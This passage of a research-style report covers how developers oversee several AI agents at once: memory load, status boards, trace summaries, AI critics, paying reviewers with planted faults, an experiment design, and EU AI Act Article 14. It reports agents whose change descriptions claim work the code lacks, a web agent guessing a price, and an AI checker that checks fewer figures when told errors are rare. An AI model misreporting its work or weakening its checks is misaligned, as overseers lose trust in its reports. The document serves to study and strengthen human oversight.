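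Notes also take effort to make and find. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* cites experiments in which reminders cut memory errors to a tenth or less, but warns that the small effort of making each one can add up. Chiu and Gilbert (2023), in *Influence of the physical effort of reminder-setting on strategic offloading*, found that people set fewer reminders when setting them took more effort, and that the reminders then compensated less for a heavier memory load. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* notes more generally that people rely more on memory when an external record takes more time or effort to use. An overseer may therefore rely on memory instead of opening a status screen that is three clicks away.

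Suppose a note takes 20 seconds to write and 10 seconds to find and read, while working out the same thing from the agent's window takes five minutes. The note saves time on average if the developer's chance of needing the fact after forgetting it is higher than:

**20 ÷ (300 − 10) = about 7%**

The half-finished answer to the test agent's question easily meets that criterion, but the filter agent's current step doesn't, because the screen already shows it and a handwritten copy would soon be wrong. Notes leave the developer with less to remember but take time to use, which is a smaller problem. They usually help, as visible earlier answers did for the Minesweeper players, but a developer with sixty notes may spend more time searching them than the notes save.

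### What a status board can hold

A status board could have an entry for each of the twelve facts about the three agents. Software can copy nine of them (the goals, current steps and last questions) from instructions and logs. The other three, which concern what each agent can affect, are harder to fill in because a list of changed files doesn't show what else depends on those files.

*Information Needs in Code Review* proposes using an agent's trace to fill part of that gap. For each piece of code the agent edited, software would report whether the agent searched for other places that use it, how many of them it opened, and whether any test covered them. The board might then show that the filter agent changed the date code, found four places that use it and opened one. The developer would know that the agent hadn't opened the other three, but still wouldn't know whether invoices work.

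The paper also recommends separating what an agent claims from what its tools recorded. It cites an analysis of 23,247 changes submitted by agents, in which the most common mismatch was a description of work that the code didn't contain. Even a true entry like "tests passed" can mislead. The entry is more informative if the board also shows whether the tests belonged to the project or the agent wrote them, and whether the agent changed them between runs.

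These entries still won't connect the test agent's question to the refund agent's code. The developer can add that connection to the board after noticing it, but the board may not make the developer more likely to notice it.

Storing information externally could even make insights less likely. According to *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, people who do this think less about the individual items and how they relate to each other. For the developer, the relation between two agents may matter more than any single entry, which is another reason to look over all three agents together before starting a review.

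### Three studies of people checking a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well displays support checking. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first, people ran three tasks at once. They could watch the agent's browser, read its trace, look through screenshots and take over whenever they liked.

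| Task | Wrong final results | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket | 1 of 9 | The log listed three items, but the basket held two |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | Usually, the agent didn't scroll down to the appetizer section |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | Most often, the agent couldn't find the youth price and guessed it |

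The agent guessed the youth price in six attempts. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Another person saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. That person hadn't forgotten anything, so a memory aid wouldn't have helped.

Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing a point. But nobody did the tasks one at a time for comparison, so the study can't show that running three at once caused the errors.

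The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished task:

- a flowchart of the agent's main steps
- a short written justification of the answer, with citations that opened the relevant screenshots
- a specification, which listed the task's requirements, whether the agent had met them, and the assumptions it had made

The researchers made the summaries by hand, and participants could still open the full trace. Eight of the 12 participants had taken part in the first study.

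| | Flowchart | Citations | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged properly when the agent was wrong | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Judged properly when the agent was right | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable," one wrote. A flowchart encourages this kind of judgement because it shows that the agent visited the right site but not that it misread the page. The specification directs attention to the result instead, but some people felt lost without an account of the agent's steps, and they went back to the full trace more often. Each format came with its own three tasks, so the specification's tasks may also have been easier.

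For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the specification and linked each requirement and assumption to the matching part of the trace. Twelve new people each judged eight finished tasks, half of them done incorrectly, with about five minutes per task. They used the new interface for four tasks and the ordinary trace for the other four.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which compares the gap between two averages with how widely individual results vary:

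**g = correction × (average with new interface − average with old interface) ÷ standard deviation**

When people correctly spotted a wrong answer, they took an average of 229.6 seconds with the new interface and 270.8 with the old one. The standard deviation, which measures the spread of the results, was about 61.7 seconds. Dividing the difference of −41.2 seconds by 61.7 gives −0.67. Small samples tend to exaggerate g, so a correction brings it to −0.65. The minus sign means that people were faster with the new interface, and the effect counts as medium by the cutoffs that Doherty and colleagues used for the letter experiments.

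| | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' g | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The ranges are wide, and the first includes zero, so the new interface may not have saved any time. Across all tasks, including the ones people got wrong, it saved only about 12 seconds.

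The small gain in accuracy seems to have come entirely from people no longer rejecting right answers. The reported averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface but made two more correct judgements with the new one. With the new interface, they were also more confident about the errors they missed.

### Too much detail or too little

These results leave display designers with a dilemma. The full trace contains the details that would reveal a fault, but it is too long for most people to read carefully. A summary is shorter, but a person or program has already decided what the reader needs to know and may have left those details out.

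An honest summary of the refund agent's work might read, "Recorded each refunded order, blocked repeat refunds, ran the tests, all passed." All of that is true, and a green tick next to "never pays the same refund twice" would also be accurate. Only the assumption "no order ever needs two refunds" would reveal the fault. But an agent that takes this for granted may not list it, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the assumptions in their study by hand. Two of their participants were wary when the list was short or empty, which seems wise.

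Linking a short summary to the original evidence partly solves this problem. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined the traces of 96 web tasks and found that an agent took about 12 steps on average, but a person needed only about three of them to check the answer. Their tool picks out the pages that matter and reopens them with the agent's searches and filters still in place. A person can then see, for example, that the agent searched the wrong town, and correct the search on that page.

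Fourteen people tried the tool. Their correct answers took an average of 130 seconds with it, compared with 168 seconds with ordinary source links and the trace. Accuracy was 82% with the tool and 75% without it, but with so few people that difference could easily be chance. The tool also missed about 14% of the pages that the researchers considered necessary evidence. If the fault is on one of those pages, a reader who looks only at the tool's selection won't find it.

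*AgentGUI* (2026) reports a larger gain from a better display of agents' traces. Eight people correctly answered 93% of questions about what an agent had done, up from 80%. But these questions tested whether people could find facts, such as how the agent had spent its time, and someone can find out exactly what the refund agent did without realizing that it was wrong.

### Splitting the work between two people

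If a colleague reviews the refund change while the developer keeps scanning, each has less to remember, but they have to tell each other what they know.

Nobody seems to have measured how much time or information people lose in such handovers during AI oversight, so any figure has to be an estimate. If two people hand work over three times an hour, and each handover takes both of them three minutes, they lose 18 of their combined 120 minutes, or 15%. They may also lose information, since people can pass on only what they realize is relevant.

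Two people could instead split the work by subject. One could scan and check the refund and test agents, which depend on the same rule, while the other scans and checks the filter agent. Neither can concentrate on one job, but each has fewer agents to follow, and one person can keep the most important connection in mind. Splitting by job probably works better for unrelated outputs, because there are few connections to miss.

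Another person can also give a second opinion. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, while the majority view of several people, usually five or six, was right 80.6% of the time. Gaining those 5.5 percentage points takes a lot of extra work, but it could be worth it for a change that affects every refund the shop pays.

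Those people worked separately, but a colleague who takes over a review usually hears what the first person thought, which may make their opinion less independent. In one example from *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people can't establish much, but it is easy to have the colleague reach a verdict before hearing the developer's.

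In practice, there may be no second person. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source AI projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. About 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author. Among changes from accounts that used automation to submit in bulk, fewer than 30% did.

### AI that explains its answers

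AI help can make people both faster and less careful. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 members of the public to judge answers that an AI had taken from articles about wildlife conservation. The researchers made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group checked the answers against the full article, another against three relevant passages, and a third against an AI-written explanation.

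| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimated from the two rows above) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

People with AI explanations accepted well over half of the wrong answers. Their overall score stayed high because they also accepted nearly all of the right ones, which made up most of the test. The differences in correct judgements weren't statistically significant, so an employer who looked only at that measure would see little cause for concern. If fewer answers were wrong, accepting everything would score even higher.

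The explanations may have been unusually misleading, because the researchers instructed the AI to justify whatever answer it received. Readers also couldn't open the article. Still, the result fits what Jain and colleagues found when they tested nine kinds of AI help on the sentences on which their AI's confidence was lowest. People judged 69.3% of these correctly without help and 73.3% when they saw the AI's search results and selected quotations. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they did better if the AI was right but worse if it was wrong, and the overall gain disappeared.

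Help can also become useless or even harmful as people get better at a task. When Jain and colleagues retested the same pool of people after more practice, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the difficult sentences, the quotations no longer made a reliable difference, and the fullest help, which included the AI's verdict and confidence, now made people less accurate.

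Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had some people read an AI's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. This improved their accuracy when the AI's own answer was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people who researched an AI's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

### AI that flags or critiques outputs

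An AI critic can find faults that a person would miss, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that critics also invent faults. The critic's flags change where people look, which is a less obvious problem.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted faults in small programs and had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews. Some reviews started from scratch, some from a critique by GPT-4, and some from a critique that listed every planted fault. Developers who had a critique mostly looked at the code it commented on. They kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised and reported more minor problems than developers working alone, but not a greater number of serious ones. Even the complete critique didn't save time, because developers still had to check each comment.

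Current models are far better than GPT-4, so their critiques should point to more of the serious faults. That makes the critiques more useful, but also gives developers more reason to ignore unflagged code. If the critic flags a slow database query in the refund change, the developer may study that line and skim the one that blocks the second refund. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) also cites a 2025 study in which developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments, but changes took longer to close.

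It may matter whether people see an AI's review before or after they form their own judgment. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar in which developers mostly preferred a tool that gave them its review at the start over one that answered questions on request, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. But Jain and colleagues cite evidence that people rely less blindly on AI advice if they have to commit to a decision before seeing it. A developer who reviews the refund change before reading the critique loses some convenience but checks the change more independently.

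AI can also decide which outputs people see. In Jain and colleagues' study, the AI alone judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly. When groups of people took over its 280 least certain judgements, accuracy rose to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when they also had the quotations. This is the best result for AI help here, and people looked at only about 15% of the sentences. However, they never saw the sentences that the AI was confident about but got wrong.

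Checking some unflagged outputs offers some protection against errors the AI misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments under SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When people reviewed only flagged cases, reducing the share of detectable errors the AI flagged from 100% to 60% cut the number of jurisdictions that met their target from 21 to 17. When unflagged cases still had a chance of ordinary review, the number fell from 27 to 25. In the simulation, though, nobody rechecked a flagged case after a failed correction, so those errors remained.

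Misplaced trust can affect an AI checker as well as a human one. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked drafts in which 30% of the figures were wrong. When the experimenters told it that the error rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per draft. Adding an instruction to treat such claims as unverified didn't help. A developer who asks a second agent to check the refund change should therefore not mention how reliable the first agent has been.

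### Choosing what to display, leave in the trace or hand over

None of these studies tested a complete procedure for dividing information between a display, a trace and a second person, so the following one is inferred from their results.

1. Before the agents start, write down the requirements, including those that seem too obvious to mention. Keep them next to the work during the check.
2. Display a fact if seeing it in the next few minutes could change what the overseer does. A waiting question qualifies, but the name of the file an agent is editing usually doesn't.
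3. Fill in the display from recorded events where possible. Mark anything that rests on the agent's word alone, and show when each entry last changed.
4. Leave routine steps in the trace, and link each displayed item to the steps behind it. Open a few other steps at random, because the selection may have left out the fault.
5. Hand a check to a second person if it needs knowledge that the overseer lacks, or if a mistake would be very costly. Keep related outputs together. Pass on the requirements, the evidence and any open questions, but hold back the verdict.
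6. Use the simplest method that can do each check, as Jarmak recommends. An automated test can count refunds, so nobody needs to do that by eye. Save the AI critique until the overseer has reached a view.

For the shop, the result might look like this:

| Item | Where it goes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The test agent's question | Display | It could change what the developer looks for in the refund code |
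| The developer's half-made answer | A note beside the question | No log contains it |
| "One refund for each return" | Display, next to the refund code | The developer needs it at every step of the check |
| "No order needs two refunds" | Display, marked as an assumption | It conflicts with the rule above |
| The order in which the refund agent edited its files | Trace | It rarely affects whether the code is right |
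| The date code that invoices also use | A colleague who knows the invoices | The developer may not know what depends on it |
| The refund change, before release | A second reviewer, without the first verdict | A fault would affect every refund |

The third and fourth rows help the refund review most. With the rule and the assumption side by side, the developer can see that they conflict without remembering either one. But if the agent doesn't list the assumption, the developer will have to find it by reading the code.

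## Testing whether memory load makes an overseer miss errors

A status board can prevent only the misses that come from forgetting. A developer who remembers everything about the other agents can still approve the refund change without noticing its fault. That might happen for at least seven other reasons, and a better display wouldn't help with most of them.

### Seven other reasons for a missed fault

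Attention drifts when people watch for a long time and little happens. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which could be so dull that an ordinary person can't help daydreaming. Reviewers' attention may drift too. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, the odds that people found one of the two bugs were 64% lower when its file came last than when it came first, though people also spent less time on later files. If declining attention is the cause, people should find fewer faults as a session goes on, whether they follow one agent or four, and a break should help. Memory load, by contrast, should cause people to miss faults as soon as they have a lot to remember. People in *Looks Fine to Me* got better during the session, so declining attention probably wasn't their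 main problem.

People also miss more faults when faults are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the pictures showed cancerous cells, students missed 51.1% of them. Majority votes did even worse, which is what the arithmetic predicts once people miss more than half. If three people each have a 48.9% chance of spotting a cancerous cell, the chance that at least two of them spot it is:

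**0.489³ + 3 × 0.489² × 0.511 = 48.4%**

The students had no other work to keep track of, so memory load can't explain these misses. When errors are rare, people are more inclined to answer that nothing is wrong, so misses rise and false alarms fall. Memory load should make good and bad outputs harder to tell apart, so misses should rise without false alarms falling.

Complacency and automation bias differ from memory overload because the overseer relies on the AI's answer instead of looking at the evidence. Sterz and colleagues note that this is most likely with a reliable system, because attending to something else is then rational. If nothing goes wrong for a while, people may develop what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". In the study by Irons and colleagues, people who saw only an AI's explanation accepted well over half of the wrong answers. A complacent overseer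 doesn't open the evidence, even with one agent to follow and time to spare, whereas an overloaded one opens it but fails to connect it with something they read earlier.

Memory load and complacency can be hard to separate because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, people rely more on mental shortcuts when they are overloaded. If people skip the evidence only when they have four agents to follow, memory load may be making them complacent.

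Agents that keep asking for permission can cause what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The closest measurement is Anthropic's finding that experienced users let Claude Code act without manual approval about twice as often as new users did, which could reflect fatigue or well-founded trust. Fatigued people should approve requests faster and faster, whether the requests are trivial or serious. This effect should depend on how many requests they have already answered, not on how many agents they are currently following.

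An overseer can miss an error because they never learned the relevant rule, rather than because they forgot it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, advanced programmers resolved silent defects about three times as often as beginners, although both groups were small. To check for a lack of expertise, an employer can ask the reviewer about the rule when they aren't busy. A developer who can't say whether two returns from one order deserve two refunds needs training or a colleague's help. If the developer answers correctly but had approved the faulty code, they may have forgotten the rule during the review.

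Some of the best evidence on how lack of time affects reviewers comes from patent offices. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. After a promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. The examiners seem unlikely to have become less knowledgeable. A reviewer who is short of time skips steps they know they should take, and finds more faults when given more time. But improvement with extra time doesn't rule out memory load as the cause of missed errors, because extra time also gives people more pauses to refresh what they are forgetting. An experiment has to hold time constant to separate the two explanations.

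### Paying people to look for rare faults

Weak incentives become a bigger problem as AI gets better. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox. As an AI system fails less often, an organization has to pay people more to put effort into reviewing work that is almost always right. The organization may sensibly decide to accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

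Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a general proof. In their model, the chance that the final output is correct is:

**1 − AI's error rate + AI's error rate × chance that the reviewer corrects an error**

Suppose a careful check costs a reviewer £1 worth of effort and corrects 80% of errors, and the employer pays a fixed reward for each correct output. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, checking raises the chance of a correct output by four percentage points, so the reward must be at least £25 per output to make checking worthwhile. At an error rate of 0.1%, it must be at least £1,250. Yin and colleagues prove that even under more complicated rules, the necessary pay grows without limit as errors become rarer, as long as pay depends only on accuracy.

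Their solution is to plant errors in a small share of outputs and pay a bonus for correcting them. If 5% of outputs contain a planted fault and a check leads to its correction 80% of the time, a £25 bonus per correction makes the £1 check worthwhile, because 5% × 80% × £25 = £1. The employer pays about £1 per output on average, however rare the AI's own faults become.

The model leaves out reviewers' motives other than money and effort, such as professional pride and the fear of causing harm. Experiments with bonuses have had mixed results. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) had 180 people classify distorted images with an AI's advice, under three pay schemes with the same maximum of £1.80. Over-reliance on the AI fell when people could earn a bonus for solving images on which the AI was unsure. When a smaller bonus was available on every image, some people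 pursued it at the expense of good decisions. Jain and colleagues found that paying people extra for accuracy neither raised their overall accuracy nor reduced their over-reliance, though it seemed to help on harder cases.

If people miss errors because their incentives are weak, a well-aimed bonus should lead them to run more relevant tests and find more faults. A bonus can't enlarge anyone's working memory, but people might take notes to earn it, so an improvement doesn't completely rule out memory load as the cause.

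### Measures and how they mislead

No single measure can identify the cause of a missed fault.

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze probe | What the overseer remembers | It counts a fact as lost even if the overseer could look it up in a second |
| Question with the display in view | How quickly the overseer can supply a fact | The answer may come from the screen, and the question may give away what matters |
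| Seeded defect | Whether the overseer finds a known fault | It may be easier to spot than a real fault, or make faults seem more common |
| Workload rating | How hard the work felt | The students whom White and colleagues studied reacted more slowly with AI help without reporting significantly more work |
| Confidence rating | How sure the overseer is | People are often confident about faults they have missed |
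| Activity log | What the overseer opened and ran, and when | Forgetting a requirement can leave the same record as never seeing why it mattered |

The best-known freeze probe is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter stops the task at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screen and asks about the situation, for example which agent is waiting for an answer, and to what question. This suits the memory claim well, because people can answer only from memory. For the same reason, a low score doesn't show that someone oversees badly. People who trust a status board may remember less because they don't need to remember more, so a board could lower their scores while making them better overseers.

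Experimenters should wait until the overseer has given a verdict before asking about facts that bear on a fault. An experimenter who stops the refund review halfway to ask about the test agent's question gives the developer the best clue to the fault.

A seeded defect is a fault planted to measure whether overseers find it. Yin and colleagues describe two ways to make one. An experimenter can alter a correct output, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce errors unlike the AI's own. The experimenter can also reuse a mistake that the AI made and somebody later corrected, which keeps the fault realistic but requires a stock of old mistakes. With either method, the results mean little if reviewers can tell which faults were planted.

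Planting faults can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images for prizes. One-fifth of the ordinary images showed cancerous cells. The researchers mixed in feedback images, for which people learned the right answer afterwards. People missed fewer cancerous cells among the ordinary images when half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells than when a fifth did. An employer who plants many faults and tells workers afterwards which ones they missed may therefore make them more alert than they normally are. That could be a good reason to keep planting faults, but it makes the measured catch rate a poor estimate of the rate before planting began.

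Overseers can also notice a fault without correcting it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest. But they were then about as likely to revise their own ratings when the AI had been right (17%) as when it had been wrong (21%). A test of oversight should therefore record separately whether people notice a fault and whether they act on it.

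### An experiment that holds time constant

No published experiment on AI oversight seems to have separated the memory claim from the time claim. An experiment with eight conditions would do so by varying whether people follow one agent or four, whether they check a change in depth or superficially, and whether they have a status board.

Each trial has three parts:

1. Scanning, for two minutes. The software shows the windows of four agents for 30 seconds each. In the four-agent conditions, people have to keep track of all of them. In the one-agent conditions, they are responsible only for the test agent and know that a colleague has the others. They still see every window and press a key whenever a row changes colour, so they can't spend the extra time rehearsing.
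2. Checking, for exactly ten minutes. Everyone receives a finished change from a fifth agent. For an in-depth check, they have to decide whether the code does what customers are owed. For a superficial one, they compare names and formatting with a list.
3. Answering. People accept or reject the change and explain why. The screen then goes blank, and everyone answers the same questions about the test agent.

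The superficial check is there to measure ordinary forgetting, so that only the additional loss after an in-depth check counts as evidence against checking.

Some changes are correct, so the experimenter can count false alarms. Others contain one of two kinds of fault. A self-contained fault is visible to anyone who compares the code with the written requirements. A linked fault, like the one in the refund change, is much easier to find for someone who remembers what the test agent asked. Everyone follows the test agent in every condition, so people who follow one agent and people who follow four have seen the same clue for the same 30 seconds.

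In the conditions with a status board, people can open the board during the check, and the ten-minute clock stops while they read it. If the clock kept running, reading the board would leave less time for checking, which would hide the board's benefits for memory.

One more condition tests the time claim directly. People follow four agents and check in depth, but they can divide the twelve minutes however they like. If they do worse than with the fixed schedule, and according to the log they scanned too little or cut the check short, the way they divided their time is the problem.

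| Explanation | Answers about the test agent | Faults found in depth | Effect of the status board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory load causes missed faults | Worse with four agents, especially after an in-depth check | Fewer linked faults with four agents, and perhaps slightly fewer self-contained ones | Restores most of the linked faults |
| Memory load causes harmless forgetting | Worse with four agents, especially after an in-depth check | No difference between one agent and four | None |
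| Lack of time | No difference on the fixed schedule, but worse when people divide the time | The same pattern | Little or none |
| Declining vigilance | Worse late in the session in every condition | Fewer late in the session in every condition | Little or none |
| Rarity, complacency, approval fatigue or weak incentives | No difference between one agent and four | Few in every condition, with few relevant tests in the log | Little or none |
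| Missing expertise | No difference between one agent and four | Few in every condition, even with relevant facts in view | Little or none |

Rarity, complacency, approval fatigue and weak incentives are in the same row because this experiment doesn't vary any of them. The experiment can show that memory load isn't needed to explain the misses, but separating those four explanations would take further trials that vary the fault rate, the number of requests or the bonus.

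The results in all three columns would have to agree to support the memory claim. If people remembered less with four agents but found as many faults, an employer would have little reason to worry about the forgetting. If they found fewer linked faults but answered the questions just as well, the cause must be something other than forgetting. Perhaps they remembered the test agent's question but were too busy reasoning about the code to see its relevance. That would still be a working-memory problem, but one of processing rather than storage, and the board might not help.

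The fixed schedule may also make memory load look less harmful than it is. People see all four agents before the check begins, and Langerock and colleagues found that the pace of processing mostly stops mattering once people have learned the whole list. In real work, updates arrive during the check. In a second version, people could hear one short update every two minutes while they review. The updates would have to be the same length in the one-agent and four-agent conditions, so that listening took the same time in both.

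### How many observations it needs

Suppose people who follow one agent find 60% of the linked faults, and the experimenter wants to be able to detect a fall to 45% among people who follow four. The usual standards are an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (the power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of observations in each condition is then:

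**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55] ÷ (0.60 − 0.45)²**

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The expression in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance. The answer is 7.84 × 0.4875 ÷ 0.0225, or about 170 per condition.

These have to be independent observations, which 170 faults checked by the same ten people would not be. Someone who finds one fault is more likely to find the next, so each extra trial from the same person adds less information:

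**observations needed = 170 × [1 + (trials per person − 1) × correlation between a person's trials]**

With four trials per person and a correlation of 0.2, the experiment would need 170 × 1.6 = 272 observations in each condition, from 68 people. Testing each person in both the one-agent and four-agent conditions would usually reduce the number needed, because it removes many of the differences between people from the comparison. But the experimenter would then need to vary the order of the conditions and use different faults each time.

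Testing whether the board helps more with four agents than with one is harder, because the test compares two differences, each of which varies by chance. Suppose that following four agents instead of one lowers the detection rate from 60% to 45% without the board but doesn't change it with the board. The experiment would then need about 340 independent observations in each of the four in-depth conditions, or roughly 1,350 in all.

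That is far more than most studies of AI oversight have. *Looks Fine to Me* had 71 usable tasks with silent defects. An experiment with 71 independent observations split between two conditions could reliably detect only a fall of about 30 percentage points or more. If an experiment with 20 people found no effect of memory load, that would be very weak evidence that there is none. The questions about the test agent need fewer people because each person can answer several of them in every trial.

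### A smaller version for an organization

An organization usually can't run 1,350 trials, but it can find out whether it has a large problem. Suppose it tests ten reviewers for eight weeks. Each week, it plants one fault among the changes each reviewer receives, using mistakes its agents really made. In alternate weeks, a colleague looks after the reviewer's other agents during the check. Half of the reviewers start with this help and half without it, and every check is allotted 20 minutes.

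This produces 80 observations, 40 with the usual agents to follow and 40 without. If reviewers find 24 of 40 faults, the true rate could be from about 45% to 75%. The test could reliably detect a fall of about 30 percentage points but could easily miss a fall of 15. After each verdict, someone should also hide the screen and ask the reviewer two or three questions about their other agents. They should ask similar questions after 20 minutes of routine work.

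Somebody has to keep a list of the planted faults and block those changes from release, whatever the reviewer decides. Reviewers should know that the organization plants faults but not when. If each reviewer checks 30 changes a week and 2% are naturally faulty, adding one planted fault a week raises the faulty share to about 5%, so even this light schedule may make people slightly more alert. The organization also shouldn't use the results to rank people, because a reviewer who finds 60% of faults in the long run would find three or fewer out of eight about one time in six.

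The overall catch rate matters less than the pattern of misses:

| What the organization sees | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss more faults when they follow other agents, mostly faults that depend on another agent's work | Memory load | Put the related facts beside the code, or assign fewer agents |
| They leave out tests they know they should run | Lack of time | Allow longer checks or accept fewer outputs |
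| They find fewer faults late in the day, whatever else they are following | Declining vigilance | Add breaks or rotate reviewers |
| They can't explain the relevant rule even when nothing else is going on | Missing expertise | Train them or choose a different reviewer |
| They approve changes without opening the evidence | Complacency or weak incentives | Ask for a verdict before showing the AI's explanation, or reward planted faults found |
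| They approve faster as requests pile up | Approval fatigue | Ask for approval less often |
| They describe the fault in a comment but approve the change | Too little authority, or pressure not to delay | Make it easier to reject a change |
| They find planted faults far more often than real ones | Recognizable planted faults | Use more realistic ones |

Some of these signs can be measured without planting faults. Most systems already log approval times and opened files, and an organization can go back through faults that customers reported to see what the reviewer did during the review.

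### Four conditions for effective oversight

A reviewer who describes a fault and then approves the change has a problem that no memory aid will fix. Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight is effective only if the overseer meets four conditions:

| Condition | In the shop | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power: the overseer can make a difference | The developer can reject the refund change | The change goes live before anyone reviews it |
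| Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation | The developer knows that each return earns a refund and what the code does | The developer forgets the test agent's question or never reads it |
| Self-control: the overseer can decide what to do and carry it out | The developer can keep their attention on the code | The developer is exhausted |
| Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risks | The developer wants customers to get their money | The developer's manager counts only finished tickets |

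Memory load mainly threatens epistemic access. But Sterz and colleagues require only that an overseer know enough to do the job, which is another reason to test people on facts relevant to a fault instead of counting everything they have forgotten.

Most of the rival causes also affect other conditions. Sterz and colleagues list both exhaustion and automation bias as threats to epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They say that severe time pressure can take away causal power, for instance if an overseer has only a fraction of a second to override an output. Accountability may make people more careful, but someone who has to write a report after every override may let a doubtful output through. Similarly, an employer who asks developers for a justification only when they reject a change makes approval easier than rejection.

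The conditions come from a philosophical analysis that doesn't include a way to measure them. Langer and colleagues, whose seminar report adopts the same four conditions, suggest measuring whether overseers detect wrong outputs, override them and follow the agreed procedure, and how well the arrangement performs in the long run. A low detection rate alone can't show which condition isn't met.

### What Article 14 requires

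In the European Union, effective oversight will become a legal requirement for some AI systems. Article 14 of the AI Act covers systems that the law classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. The shop's refund agent probably wouldn't qualify, but a system that ranks job applicants could. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

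- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

The ability to override and stop a system corresponds to causal power, and the ability to understand, monitor and interpret it corresponds to epistemic access. Article 14 covers self-control and intentions in less detail, apart from the clause on over-reliance. It sets no limit on how many systems one person may follow and no minimum time for a check. An overseer with twelve agents and a working stop button might have everything on the list and still lack the spare memory or time to use it.

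Being aware of a bias also doesn't stop people from having it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. It also argues that the law focuses on the companies that provide AI systems, and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. That context includes the number of agents each person oversees, which the organization using the system usually decides.

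The requirements in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, applies them from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products. Systems in use before those dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

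Organizations preparing for these dates have little official guidance on what counts as effective. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the supporting standards for high-risk systems has appeared, on quality management, and that the others are still in development.

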